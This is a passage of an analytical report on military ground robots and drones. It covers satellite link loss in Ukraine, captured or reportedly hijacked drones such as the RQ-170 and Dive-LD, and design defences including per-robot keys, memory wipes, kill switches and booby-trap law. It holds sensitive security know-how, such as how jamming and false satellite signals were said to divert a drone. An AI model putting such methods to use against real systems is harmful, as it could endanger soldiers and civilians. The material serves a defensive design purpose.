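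The reported speed limit varied. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives limits from 72 to 161 km/h for different units and machines, and says that SpaceX raised the limit to 160 km/h on 15 October. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit started at 160 km/h, fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on the morning of 15 October that the system was working, but Militarnyi reported that service was not fully back a day later.

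The cause is also in dispute. Militarnyi states that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House, which was then in a dispute with Ukraine's president. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that both the White House and Elon Musk denied responsibility. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault. He told Militarnyi that ordinary terminals in the area already cut out above roughly 70 km/h, a limit imposed after Russian users were blocked, and that special military accounts are exempt. The lowest reported limits are close to that figure, so some accounts may have lost their exemption, which would have looked the same to operators whether somebody ordered it or a program did it by mistake.

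The Starlink restrictions affected fast drones. Meduza reported that several operations failed, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Cancels Drone Missions as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield Communications* reported cancelled missions and links that dropped above 110 km/h. Ground robots probably kept their connections because they travel well below that speed. The example robot's top speed is 18 km/h, and a Ukrainian mine-clearing robot that Rivero describes keeps pace with infantry at 4 km/h.

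A complete cut would have stopped ground robots too, all at the same time. If ten robots each have a 20% chance of losing their link on a mission and the causes are independent, all ten lose it together about once in ten million missions. If all ten use one satellite service, a single decision or fault at the supplier can disconnect them all. They would then start for home at about the same moment, perhaps along the same road.

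### Backup links and finding the way home

The obvious precaution is a second link. If the example robot's backup also fails in 20% of missions, independently of the first link, the robot loses both in only 4%, or 20 missions in 500. Suppose instead that a quarter of the failures have a shared cause, such as a wide-band jammer or a hit that destroys both aerials. The formula used earlier for the two firing relays then gives 0.25 × 0.2 + (0.75 × 0.2)² = 0.0725, or about 36 missions in 500, which is still far fewer than the 100 in which a robot with one link loses contact. A satellite terminal and a backup radio share fewer causes of failure than two radios do, though Rivero notes that Starlink often delivers as little as 10 megabits a second in Ukraine, which results in poor video.

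A relay is a drone or mast that passes messages over obstacles such as hills and houses. If an enemy destroys it, every robot that relies on it loses contact. Small drones also have to be replaced often because they can't stay up for long. If each one can fly for 40 minutes, a six-hour mission needs nine in turn.

A fibre-optic cable unwinds behind the robot and carries the signal as light, so a radio jammer cannot affect it. But shellfire, a sharp stone or another vehicle can cut the cable, and the spool limits how far the robot can go. A tracked robot that turns round may also drive over its own cable. An enemy who finds the cable can follow it to the robot or the operator.

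Without any link, the robot has to find its own way, often without satellite navigation, because an enemy who jams the radio link may well jam satellite signals too. It can measure how far its tracks have turned and use a gyroscope for direction, but the errors build up. A heading error of one degree puts the robot 87 metres to one side after five kilometres, enough to miss a bridge or enter a minefield. The robot can correct its position by comparing the view from its cameras with stored pictures, except in darkness, smoke or fresh snow, or after shelling has changed the landscape. The road it came by is the easiest to follow because the robot has the best pictures of it, but an enemy can also predict that route most easily.

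## What an enemy gains from a captured robot

An enemy who finds the example robot stuck on its way home can turn it on the army that sent it, read the data and keys in its memory, copy its design, or learn its weaknesses and exploit them in the rest of the fleet. There is good evidence that enemies have obtained robots' data and copied their designs. The evidence that they have found and used weaknesses is patchier, and an armed robot firing on its owners is still mostly a fear.

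### Seizure, takeover and listening in

News reports use "captured" and "hacked" for three different events. In a physical seizure, somebody collects the robot after a crash, a breakdown or a lost link, and may need only a rope to do it. In a takeover by signals, the enemy makes a working robot go where he wants, either by sending commands that it accepts as its operator's or by feeding it false positions so that it steers itself to the wrong place. False positions alone don't give him control over a weapon. In eavesdropping, the enemy receives what the robot transmits, usually video, without affecting the robot or alerting its operator.

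| | Turn it on its owners | Read data and keys | Copy the design | Learn its weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical seizure** | After repairs or with a new radio | If the memory is readable | Yes | Yes |
| **Takeover by signals** | Only if forged commands reach the weapon | Once he has the robot in his hands | Once he has the robot in his hands | Yes, since the takeover exploits one |
| **Listening in** | No | Only what the robot transmits | No | A little |

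### Data and keys

The deadliest of these cases involved intercepted drone footage, not a captured robot. In September 1997 Israeli naval commandos entered an orchard near Ansariya, in Lebanon, where Hezbollah had planted bombs, and 11 of them died. For years the Israeli army assumed that the ambush had happened by chance. An army investigation eventually concluded that Hezbollah had planned it with footage from an Israeli drone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF encrypting drones after Hizbullah accessed footage*. Ynetnews' *What really went wrong in botched 1997 Shayetet 13 operation?* reports that the military confirmed the interception 20 years after the raid.

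American forces later had the same weakness. Gorman, Dreazen and Cole (2009), in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*, reported that militants in Iraq regularly recorded live video from Predator drones with a $26 program called SkyGrabber, because part of the link was unprotected. The video could show them which buildings and roads the military was watching. But a senior defence official said there was no evidence that they could jam or take control of the aircraft, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to the word "hack" because it led readers to imagine militants commandeering Predators and their missiles.

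In *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), an unnamed official says that the military had already dealt with the hacking. That claim was probably premature, since other officials said the same year that they were still working to encrypt all drone video from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The military had reportedly known about the unencrypted video since its operations in Bosnia in the mid-1990s.

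A captured robot can hold far more information than it transmits. The example robot's memory contains recorded pictures, maps and radio keys. It also contains all three of the robot's routes home, so an enemy who reads it knows where to lay mines. Pictures and routes go out of date within days or weeks, but a radio key works until the army changes it.

Suppose the army loses ten robots in 500 missions and the enemy recovers five of them in good condition. If the enemy has a 20% chance of extracting the keys from each, the chance of getting at least one set is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If every robot uses the same keys, one set may let the enemy watch the whole fleet's video and forge commands to any robot in it.

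There is no public proof that anyone extracted a robot's keys in any of the captures described here. Both sides have reasons to keep quiet about such an extraction, so the lack of proof is only weak reassurance.

### Seizures at sea

Uncrewed craft at sea are easy to seize because they are slow and often far from help. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat and took an American underwater glider off the Philippines while a US survey ship was trying to recover it. The Pentagon described the glider as an unclassified system that measures salinity, temperature and the speed of sound (Cronk, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*). China returned it four days later (Cook, 2016, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*).

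The known loss was therefore four days' access to unclassified equipment and readings. The readings may still have shown China which waters interested the US Navy, because the glider had just completed a military survey and navies need to know the speed of sound in water to find submarines.

Iran seized three Saildrone Explorers, small uncrewed sailing craft that scientists also use, in late August and early September 2022. It released the first after four hours and the other two after 18 hours, according to a chronology from the United States Institute of Peace. American warships were close by each time. The U.S. Navy (2022) said the last two were unarmed and had been taking unclassified photographs. According to The Times of Israel's *US naval drones briefly seized by Iran returned without cameras*, those two came back without their cameras, and it was unclear whether the Iranians had removed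 them or they had fallen off as sailors moved the craft in and out of the water.

A more serious loss followed on 8 September 2026, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards displayed a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre uncrewed submarine built by the American company Anduril. The Guards said they had trapped it at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, a claim that Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, could not verify. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the vehicle had broken down and was "essentially dead in the water for more than a day", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*. The American account is more plausible, though unflattering, because it means a $2.5 million vehicle was left drifting near an enemy's coast for more than a day.

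Central Command also said that the Dive-LD had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. But it had been surveying the area in support of operations, and any record of its route could show Iran which waters American forces had examined. An Anduril spokesperson told The Jerusalem Post that its designers expected some of these vehicles to be lost, which is sensible for a cheap robot but doesn't settle what Iran can learn from this one.

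Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute expects Iranian engineers to copy the mechanical parts of the captured drone but says the software has built-in defences, according to Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026). Other analysts in the article expect Iran to gain a propaganda victory and some help with its own designs, but no decisive military advantage.

### How Iran got the RQ-170

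In December 2011 Iranian television showed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone. It had come down near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran. One wing was dented, and banners hid the undercarriage.

The Iranian account comes mainly from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists jammed the link to the drone's operators, which made it switch to autopilot, and then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. He said they did not need to break into its remote control, and that the landing damaged the drone's belly because the site's altitude differed from the base's by a few metres.

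American officials said the drone had malfunctioned, strayed into Iran and crashed. One of them told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". But they could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft in such good condition.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, several American specialists doubted the engineer's story. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam an encrypted satellite signal at high altitude and replace it with a false one that the drone's computer accepted. Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh thought Iran's air defences could not have found the drone. But an aviation website suggested that a system Iran had recently received from Russia might have detected the drone's own transmissions.

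Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, argued that a country with such an ability would not reveal it. This objection is weaker because the engineer did not know at first that the newspaper would publish his account, and an Iranian general had already told a news agency that September that Iran could divert satellite-guided missiles. The damage is also inconclusive, because a hidden, broken undercarriage fits both a slightly misjudged landing and a rough glide to the ground.

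Most of the experts thought a breakdown more likely, and they were probably right, since far fewer things would have had to happen. But the Iranian account is not absurd. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, said even military satellite navigation was very susceptible to manipulation, and researchers had described the conditions for such a takeover at a conference that October.

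Even if the engineer told the truth, one success would not show that the method was reliable. He said Iran had been watching American drones since 2007. If Iran had tried a method with a 2% chance of success on each of 100 flights, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, and the public would hear only about the successes.

President Obama publicly asked for the drone back. Iran refused and said it had taken the drone apart, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Covert US-Iran war bubbles over with claims of drone capture*. Iran later unveiled drones that "appeared to draw heavily on its design", according to Reuters. Iran clearly copied the general shape, but analysts can't tell much from that about whether it also reproduced the coatings, sensors and software, which are harder to copy and probably made up most of the original's value.

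### Iran's claims in 2026

Iran claimed several more drone takeovers in the autumn of 2026, during its war with the United States. RT en Español's *Irán exhibe dos drones estadounidenses capturados tras tomar su control* (2026) reports that on 5 November the Revolutionary Guards said their navy had taken control of two American LUCAS attack drones and landed them safely. Bahtic's *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that on 16 November they said they had captured an MQM-170 intact, their fourth of that type and their eighth drone in the area. Press TV's *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026) reported the claim of a tenth on 6 December.

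Press TV is Iranian state television, RT is Russian state media, and Bahtic relies on the Guards' own statement. The claims are easier to believe than the one about the RQ-170, because the MQM-170 is a cheap aircraft that its maker sells mainly as a flying target, and it probably has much less protection than a stealth drone. But Iran has overstated its captures before. In 2012 it presented a small ScanEagle drone as American, although the aircraft had no US military markings and other Gulf countries flew the same type.

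An undamaged drone does not prove that an enemy took control of it, because light drones can survive an unplanned landing. In March 2026, a LUCAS drone apparently came down almost whole in the Iraqi desert, and its condition could be explained without hacking.

### From the Shahed to LUCAS and back

The clearest case of copying is the American copy of Iran's Shahed-136, a 3.5-metre drone of foam and plywood that flies a set route to its target and explodes. Dawson writes in *The irony of the US repurposing Iranian drone tech to attack Iran* that the United States covertly tried to capture some of these drones. Sandboxx reports that engineers then copied the drone part by part.

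The American military originally copied an Iranian drone to give its air defences a realistic practice target. In 2024, after building the target, it decided to use the design as a weapon too, according to Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran* (2026). The resulting Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) took about 18 months to develop and costs about $35,000. Its first confirmed use in combat was by American forces against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged the copying, saying the Americans had taken the Iranian drones home, "made them better, and fired them right back". By mid-March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce LUCAS, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports.

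Whether LUCAS is better depends on the job. According to Dawson, the Shahed has a range of more than 1,500 kilometres and carries a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms, while the American practice version has a range of 644 kilometres and carries 18 kilograms. But LUCAS drones have a camera and satellite equipment that most Shaheds lack, so operators may be able to change the target during the flight.

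The Americans could copy the Shahed quickly because it is simple. Its engine is itself a copy of a German one for light aircraft. A stealth drone contains more secrets, but an enemy may lack the factories to reproduce them. An army that builds cheap robots should assume that a capable enemy can make the same machine within a year or two, perhaps in greater numbers. The enemy may not have to capture one if an ally supplies the technology. Iran gave Russia the technology to make Shaheds, and Russian improvements have since reached Iran.

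Video of the LUCAS in Iraq was online by 2 March, according to Militarnyi's *United States Used Its Own Copy of the Shahed Drone*, two days after the type's first confirmed use. The aircraft's identification rests on images and social media posts, and NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* treats it with caution. OSMP, an online archive of munition photographs, has separately identified a LUCAS from the war with what appears to be a Starlink antenna. Elon Musk says the drones use only Starshield, the government version.

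Iran would learn little from the airframe of a captured LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's own Shahed-136. It would learn more from the communications equipment, which varies from drone to drone. According to TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*, some have a satellite terminal and pass messages to simpler drones nearby by short-range radio. An enemy could therefore learn much more from one captured LUCAS than from another that looks almost identical.

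### Weaknesses in the rest of the fleet

The American practice targets are also the best evidence that armies study captured robots to learn how to defeat others like them. A crew that trains against an accurate copy can learn how a Shahed appears on radar and what brings it down. The public cannot tell how many real Shaheds this training has helped to destroy, because crews also learn from real attacks.

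The evidence from Iran is mainly testimony. The engineer said his colleagues had worked out their attack on the RQ-170 by taking apart simpler American drones that Iran had captured or shot down earlier. If Iran really has taken over four MQM-170s by radio, that would be stronger evidence, because it would mean Iran had exploited the same weakness in one aircraft after another.

The capture of one robot can lead to the loss of many more. Suppose the example robot's army loses ten robots a month, and the enemy learns something from one of them that lets it take or destroy 15 a month instead. If the engineers need six months to find and correct the fault, the army loses 30 extra robots because of one capture. Different types of robot can also share a fault. Anduril used the Dive-LD as a testbed for Ghost Shark, a larger Australian submarine, so a weakness that Iran finds in the Dive-LD might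 also exist in Ghost Shark.

An enemy who captures the example robot and gets its target-recognition software running on a bench can show it thousands of pictures of disguised vehicles and keep the disguises that work. The army would not know about these trials until its robots began to miss real targets.

AI tools should make captured software quicker to analyse, since models that can prove properties of compiled code can presumably also search an enemy's code for mistakes. It is unclear how much time this would save on a real robot. The software may be encrypted, and published accounts of these captures do not describe any such use of AI.

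### A robot turned on its owners

After the RQ-170 came down, the security specialist David Aitel told The Christian Science Monitor that an armed drone firing on friendly troops or an embassy would be a "nightmare scenario". That did not happen in any of the cases above. The RQ-170 was unarmed, the Iraqi militants only watched video, and even by Iran's own account the drones it took over in 2026 simply landed.

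Reuse after a physical seizure is much easier. Soldiers who recover a small attack drone can fit their own radio and use it against its former owners without breaking any encryption. Public evidence of this from the war in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 is thin and consists largely of soldiers' accounts and videos. There seems to be no reliable count of captured drones or ground robots that the other side has reused. Some Ukrainian drones reportedly carry booby-trapped software, which suggests that their makers expect Russians to try to reuse them.

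A reused drone adds little to an army that already has thousands of them. A ground robot is worth more, though Russian drones destroy most of those that Ukraine loses, so there may often be little left to drive away. Soldiers who captured the example robot would probably start by unbolting its machine gun. It would be more worrying if they repaired the vehicle, loaded it with explosives and sent it back, because the soldiers who lost it would recognise it as their own and let it come close.

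## Designing a robot on the assumption that some will be captured

An army that sends robots close to an enemy will have some captured in working order. Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that an enemy can trap a robot and recover it intact, whereas a tank or an aircraft is usually badly damaged before it is captured. A sensible design rule is that the loss of one robot must not endanger the others, so nothing inside it should let the enemy command another robot or find the next one's route.

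A US Department of Defense directive requires some of this for armed robots. Their anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. The directive doesn't specify how long the protection must last, so a buyer should specify this in the contract. For the example robot, the contract might require that a skilled team with a captured vehicle would need at least two weeks to extract the radio keys. That could be long enough for an army that changes its keys every week.

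### Carrying little and encrypting it

The simplest protection is to store less data on the robot. The example robot needs a map of the ground it will cross today, but it doesn't need last month's video. If mechanics erase its recordings after every mission, a captor gets one day of video instead of thirty.

Encryption protects the data left on a captured robot. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone crashed into an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on The New York Times, reports that the small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of this and other Molniyas had no encryption, so Ukrainian officials could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code that specified which objects to attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target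 and killed three*, also reports that the code was readable. The drones had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks, and defenders who know this can cover or move the tanks.

Encryption would have helped the Russians only if they had kept the key out of the wreckage. The Molniyas had no radio antennas, so each had to carry everything it needed to read its own files. One solution is to load the key just before launch into memory that goes blank when the power fails, as it probably will in a crash. This has few drawbacks for a drone that flies one way. The example robot has to restart after a power cut, so it needs a key that survives one, preferably stored in a chip that erases the key when someone opens the case.

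Recordings are easier to protect because the robot never needs to read them. In public-key encryption, one key locks a file and a different key unlocks it. The robot carries only the locking key, and the unlocking key stays at headquarters. A captor who extracts everything in the robot's memory still can't watch its old video, but the army's accident investigators can if they recover the robot.

None of this hides the robot's shape or mechanical parts. American engineers could have copied the Shahed's airframe for LUCAS no matter how well the Shahed's makers had encrypted its software.

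### Commands, keys and software updates

The example robot should obey only commands that come from its own operator. The usual method uses a secret key that the robot shares with the control unit:

1. The control unit numbers each command and calculates a short code, called a tag, from the command, its number and the key.
2. The robot repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key.
3. It obeys if the tags match and the number is higher than that of the last command it accepted.

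The numbering stops an enemy from reusing a recorded fire command. A longer tag is harder to guess. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, which an enemy trying 1,000 a second would exhaust in about 50 days. At the same rate, trying every 64-bit value would take nearly 600 million years.

A correct tag shows which key produced the command, but not who is holding the control unit. If soldiers lose a control unit, the army has to cancel the unit's keys before the enemy can use them. If all 1,000 robots in a fleet share one key, mechanics have to load a new key into every robot, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each. If each robot has its own key and the lost unit controlled ten robots, they have to replace only ten keys.

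Robots that exchange video with each other also need a shared key. After a capture, the army can send a new shared key to each remaining robot, encrypted with that robot's own key. Any robot out of contact at the time will have to collect the new key at its base.

Software updates need a signature. The army signs each update with a private key that never leaves its offices, and the robot carries only the public key that checks the signature, so taking the robot apart doesn't help an enemy sign his own software. He might still load an old version that the army signed before it discovered a serious fault, so the robot should refuse any version older than the newest it has run. This check has to cover updates loaded through the maintenance socket as well as those sent by radio.

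A signature shows who approved a program, but not whether the program is correct, which the formal proofs address. The whole fleet also depends on the signing key staying secret. Lin and colleagues compare the danger of a rogue officer taking control of military robots to the same worry about nuclear weapons, and call for safeguards in procedures as well as in the technology. Requiring signatures from two separate offices is one such safeguard.

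Separate keys don't protect against a software mistake that lets an enemy skip the key check. Every robot with the same software would have the same mistake. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, therefore argues that an army must consider the damage that all identical weapons in operation could do together. For example, 1,000 of the example robots with 400 rounds each would carry 400,000 rounds. The designer can reduce the danger by never letting one message unlock more than one gun, and by keeping physical limits, such as the end-stops, that no message can remove.

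### The memory wipe and its two failure modes

A memory wipe, which engineers call zeroisation, automatically erases the keys and data of a robot that seems lost. If the robot encrypts its storage, it only has to erase the key. Overwriting a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a 500-gigabyte disk takes about 17 minutes at 500 megabytes a second.

The wipe can fail when an enemy captures the robot, or it can erase a robot that nobody has captured. Suppose the army sends robots on 5,000 missions and loses 50 of them, or 1%, to capture. The wipe works in 95% of captures and fires falsely in 0.2% of the other 4,950 missions. The enemy can read 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 robots, and the army disables 4,950 × 0.002 = 9.9 of its own. About one wipe in six erases a robot that was never captured, even though false wipes are rare on any single mission.

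A designer can usually reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. The wipe might respond to an opened cover, to movement while the motors are off (which suggests that somebody is towing the robot) or to a long silence on the radio. Making it respond to weaker signs gives results like these, where the middle row is the case above:

| Setting | Works in captures | False wipes, other missions | Robots the enemy can read | Good robots disabled |
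|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0.02% | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.2% | 2.5 | 10 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 2% | 0.5 | 99 |

Moving from the cautious to the middle setting disables about nine more good robots but keeps 7.5 more captured ones unreadable, which seems worthwhile. Moving from the middle to the sensitive setting disables another 89 good robots to keep two more captured ones unreadable, and few armies would accept that.

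The designer can also make a false wipe less harmful. A robot without keys can't receive its operator's commands, so a false wipe mid-mission may strand it in the open, where the enemy can capture it. After a long silence, the example robot could erase its recordings immediately, but erase its keys and routes home only if somebody opens the cover. A soldier with a portable key loader should be able to restore a wiped robot in a few minutes.

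The rates in the table come from tests, and an enemy can change them. If losing radio contact is enough to trigger the wipe, a jammer that runs for long enough will disable every robot in the area, however low the false-wipe rate was in tests. If captors learn to prevent the wipe after ten captures, perhaps by cutting a particular wire first, they can read all of the remaining 40 robots instead of the two expected at the 95% rate.

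### Why separate keys matter more than a better wipe

If the whole fleet shares one key, a single failed wipe is enough to expose the key. If a wipe works 95% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 50 captures is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. At 99%, the chance is still 39%. To get it below 5%, the army would need a wipe that fails no more than about once in 1,000 captures, even as enemy engineers practise defeating it.

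If each robot has its own key and the wipe works 95% of the time, 50 captures expose an average of 2.5 keys, each belonging to a robot the army has already lost. Without a wipe, the same captures would expose only 50 such keys. A designer with a limited budget should therefore give each robot its own key before improving the wipe.

The army still has to cancel a lost robot's keys quickly. Otherwise a captor can impersonate the robot and send its operator false pictures or a false position, perhaps to lure a recovery team into an ambush.

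Reviewers should check that no robot's key can be worked out from secrets stored in another. A supplier might calculate each robot's key from its serial number and one master secret, and store that secret in every vehicle so that mechanics can replace keys easily. The keys would all be different, but anyone who extracted the master secret from one robot could calculate the other robots' keys.

### The kill-switch dilemma

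If an enemy repairs a captured robot and drives it towards its former owners, the owners will want to stop it remotely. But Lin and colleagues warned that a kill switch may itself be "a key vulnerability" that an enemy can exploit. If the same stop code works on all 1,000 robots in a fleet, an enemy who learns it can halt them all just before attacking.

American designers can't avoid the dilemma by leaving the switch out, because the ethical principles that the directive applies to AI in weapons include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

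Authenticated stop commands, with a different key for each robot, keep an enemy from forging a stop, but the enemy can still block a genuine one by jamming the radio or putting the robot in a metal shed. These commands therefore work well on a robot that has a software fault but is still in its owner's hands, and much less well against a captor, who can unplug the receiver.

Another approach is to let the robot work only while it holds a recently renewed permission, so that blocking the radio eventually stops it instead of keeping it running. The example robot's gun already locks this way after half a second without a valid message. For the tracks, the unit could load a 12-hour permission before each six-hour mission, so a captured robot would not drive the next day.

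Jamming the renewal signal is another way for the enemy to stop robots, though a slow one if each permission lasts long enough. If the tracks needed a new permission every ten minutes, 11 minutes of jamming would strand every robot in range. The robot also has to measure the 12 hours with its own protected clock. If it took the time from satellites, false signals like those Iran says it used on the RQ-170 could make it keep accepting an expired permission.

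Local interlocks work without the radio. For example, a red button on the hull lets a soldier stop a robot that is about to run over somebody. An enemy soldier can press it too, but this only stops the robot and locks its gun, and he could have immobilized the robot without the button. Anybody may put the robot into its safe state, but only an authenticated operator may release it. This rule suits a supply vehicle better than an air defence weapon, whose safe state may leave people undefended.

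Together these measures largely resolve the dilemma for the example robot. The enemy can still stop it, at least by jamming, but he can't use the stop function to command it. The measures fail against a captor with a workshop, who can connect his own computer and radio directly to the track motors. Soldiers need a simpler defence against that, such as a daily list of missing vehicles and an order to treat any robot on the list as hostile.

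### Explosives and the law on booby-traps

Some protections against capture would use force. Lin and colleagues discuss letting robots defend themselves, partly to avoid capture and hacking, but recognise that this conflicts with holding fire to protect bystanders. If the example robot broke down in a village, the first people to approach it might be curious children or its own recovery team.

A self-destruct charge is more limited, but it can fail in the same two ways as the wipe, with much worse consequences. At the rates used above, about ten charges would go off in robots that nobody had captured. If soldiers stand next to the robot for a fifth of each mission, while they load or repair it, about two of those explosions would happen beside them. The charge would also fail to go off in 2.5 captured robots, leaving it live for whoever found them later.

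InternetUA's *У Нікополі ворожий дрон вибухнув у руках 16-річного хлопця* (September 2026) reported that a 16-year-old in Nikopol, Ukraine, had found an unexploded attack drone and taken it away to examine it. It blew up in his hands as he tried to take it apart, and he went to hospital with shrapnel wounds. The explosive was probably the drone's ordinary warhead, but a failed self-destruct charge would be just as dangerous to a civilian who opened the case.

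The main treaty on booby-traps is *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It defines a booby-trap as a device meant to kill or injure that "functions unexpectedly" when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object, or does something apparently safe. A charge that kills whoever opens a robot's cover probably fits this definition, and one that goes off when somebody merely comes near might also count as an anti-personnel mine. A tiny charge that burns out a memory chip inside a sealed case is probably not a booby-trap, since its purpose is to destroy data.

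Some booby-traps are legal. The treaty bans portable ones that look harmless and are specifically designed and built to contain explosives. Gary Pattison, a Canadian military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Booby-traps and “Apparently Harmless” Portable Objects* (2025) that this ban covers imitations of civilian objects, not of military equipment. He relies partly on a 1976 British draft of the ban, which expressly exempted military equipment and supplies. On that reading, the ban wouldn't cover the example robot, which is too heavy to carry and plainly military. A small quadcopter of a type hobbyists also fly would be harder to classify.

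Other rules would apply to a booby-trapped robot in any case. The army must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. It may not attach a booby-trap to medical supplies or to a wounded person, so a booby-trapped robot could not evacuate casualties. In towns where no ground fighting is under way or imminent, the trap must be on or close to a military objective, or the army must protect civilians with measures such as fences or warnings. The army must also record the precise location of every booby-trap, which is difficult if the robot drove off by itself after losing contact. The treaty binds Russia and Ukraine, but it covers only use on land.

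The treaty also sets a legal limit on failure rates, which is rare. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days in at least 90% of cases. They also need a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% of the mines survive the first mechanism and the two fail independently, the backup may fail no more than once in 100. These limits are a useful comparison for a robot's self-destruct charge, though they don't apply to it as such. Under the 120-day standard, 50 captured robots should leave no more than 0.05 live charges on average, compared with 2.5 in the earlier example.

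Explosives are hard to justify for the example robot. Erasing the encryption key protects the data just as well, and nobody is killed if a false alarm triggers the erasure. An explosive charge would also destroy the vehicle, but a tracked carrier with a machine gun has few mechanical secrets to protect.

### Malware said to be in Ukrainian drones

Software can also make a captured robot harder to reuse or study. In 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its drones. The malware could reportedly burn out the USB port of a connected computer or of the drone itself (the reports are unclear on which), block attempts to reload the drone's software, and take over a reused drone and reveal its new operator's location.

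The sourcing is weak. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* summarises a Forbes article by Vikram Mittal and traces the list of effects to a Reddit post about a video on social media. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* relies on Forbes and unnamed independent analysts, and says the video appears to come from Russian sources. Neither outlet cites confirmation from a Ukrainian official or an examination of the code. The two reports should count as roughly one piece of evidence, since both depend largely on the same video.

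Some of the claims are plausible. Many ordinary chips have a setting that blocks attempts to read or replace their software, and a drone with a radio could transmit its position. Damaging a port takes suitable electronics as well as code. But nobody has shown how many drones carried such malware, or whether it ever exposed a Russian operator.

An army that put equipment-damaging malware in its own drones would have to protect its mechanics, because they also connect laptops to recovered drones. Like a false wipe, the malware could harm the army's own side by mistake, but the damage would be harder to undo because loading a new key won't repair a burnt-out port.

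### Replacing the algorithms in the field

Giving each robot its own key is of little use if an enemy can break the algorithm that uses the keys, because all the robots normally run the same algorithm. A robot may stay in service for 15 years, and mathematicians or AI models may find a weakness in the algorithm during that time.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had found mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing models it had not yet released. They say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so an army can't tell from the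 announcement whether its robots are affected.

Moving to new algorithms once may not be enough, because researchers have had less time to find weaknesses in them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in production was affected.

The designer should therefore make the algorithms replaceable by a signed update. If a chip can run only one algorithm, mechanics may have to open 1,000 robots to change it, many of them at the front. The new algorithm also has to fit the hardware. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, take at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. At 20 commands a second, they would add almost 400 kilobits a second to the radio link, which is a good reason to keep using short tags for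 commands and save signatures for updates.

Updates depend on a signature, so an enemy who can forge one can install whatever he likes. One precaution is to require two signatures on every update, made with algorithms based on different mathematics. If one algorithm is broken, the other still protects the update that replaces the broken one. Once a robot has switched to a new algorithm, it should not return to the old one, because an enemy who can break only the old algorithm will try to make the robot use it again.

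## How robots and their operators misread a battlefield

A robot with sound software, secure keys and a clear radio link can still help to kill the wrong person. A person or program has to work out from a confused picture what is there, whose side it is on, what it is doing and whether the law allows an attack, a task called situation assessment. On the example robot, the camera software does the early part and the operator does the rest.

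### From a shape to a decision

| Step | Question | How the example robot or its operator might get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is anything there? | A net hides a man, or a sun-warmed rock looks like one |
| Classify | What sort of thing is it? | The software marks a combine harvester as a tank |
| Identify the side | Whose is it? | Both armies drive the same make of truck |
| Judge the behaviour | What is it doing? | A man clearing a ditch seems to be burying a mine |
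| Judge the law | May we attack it? | The gunner has dropped his weapon and raised his hands |

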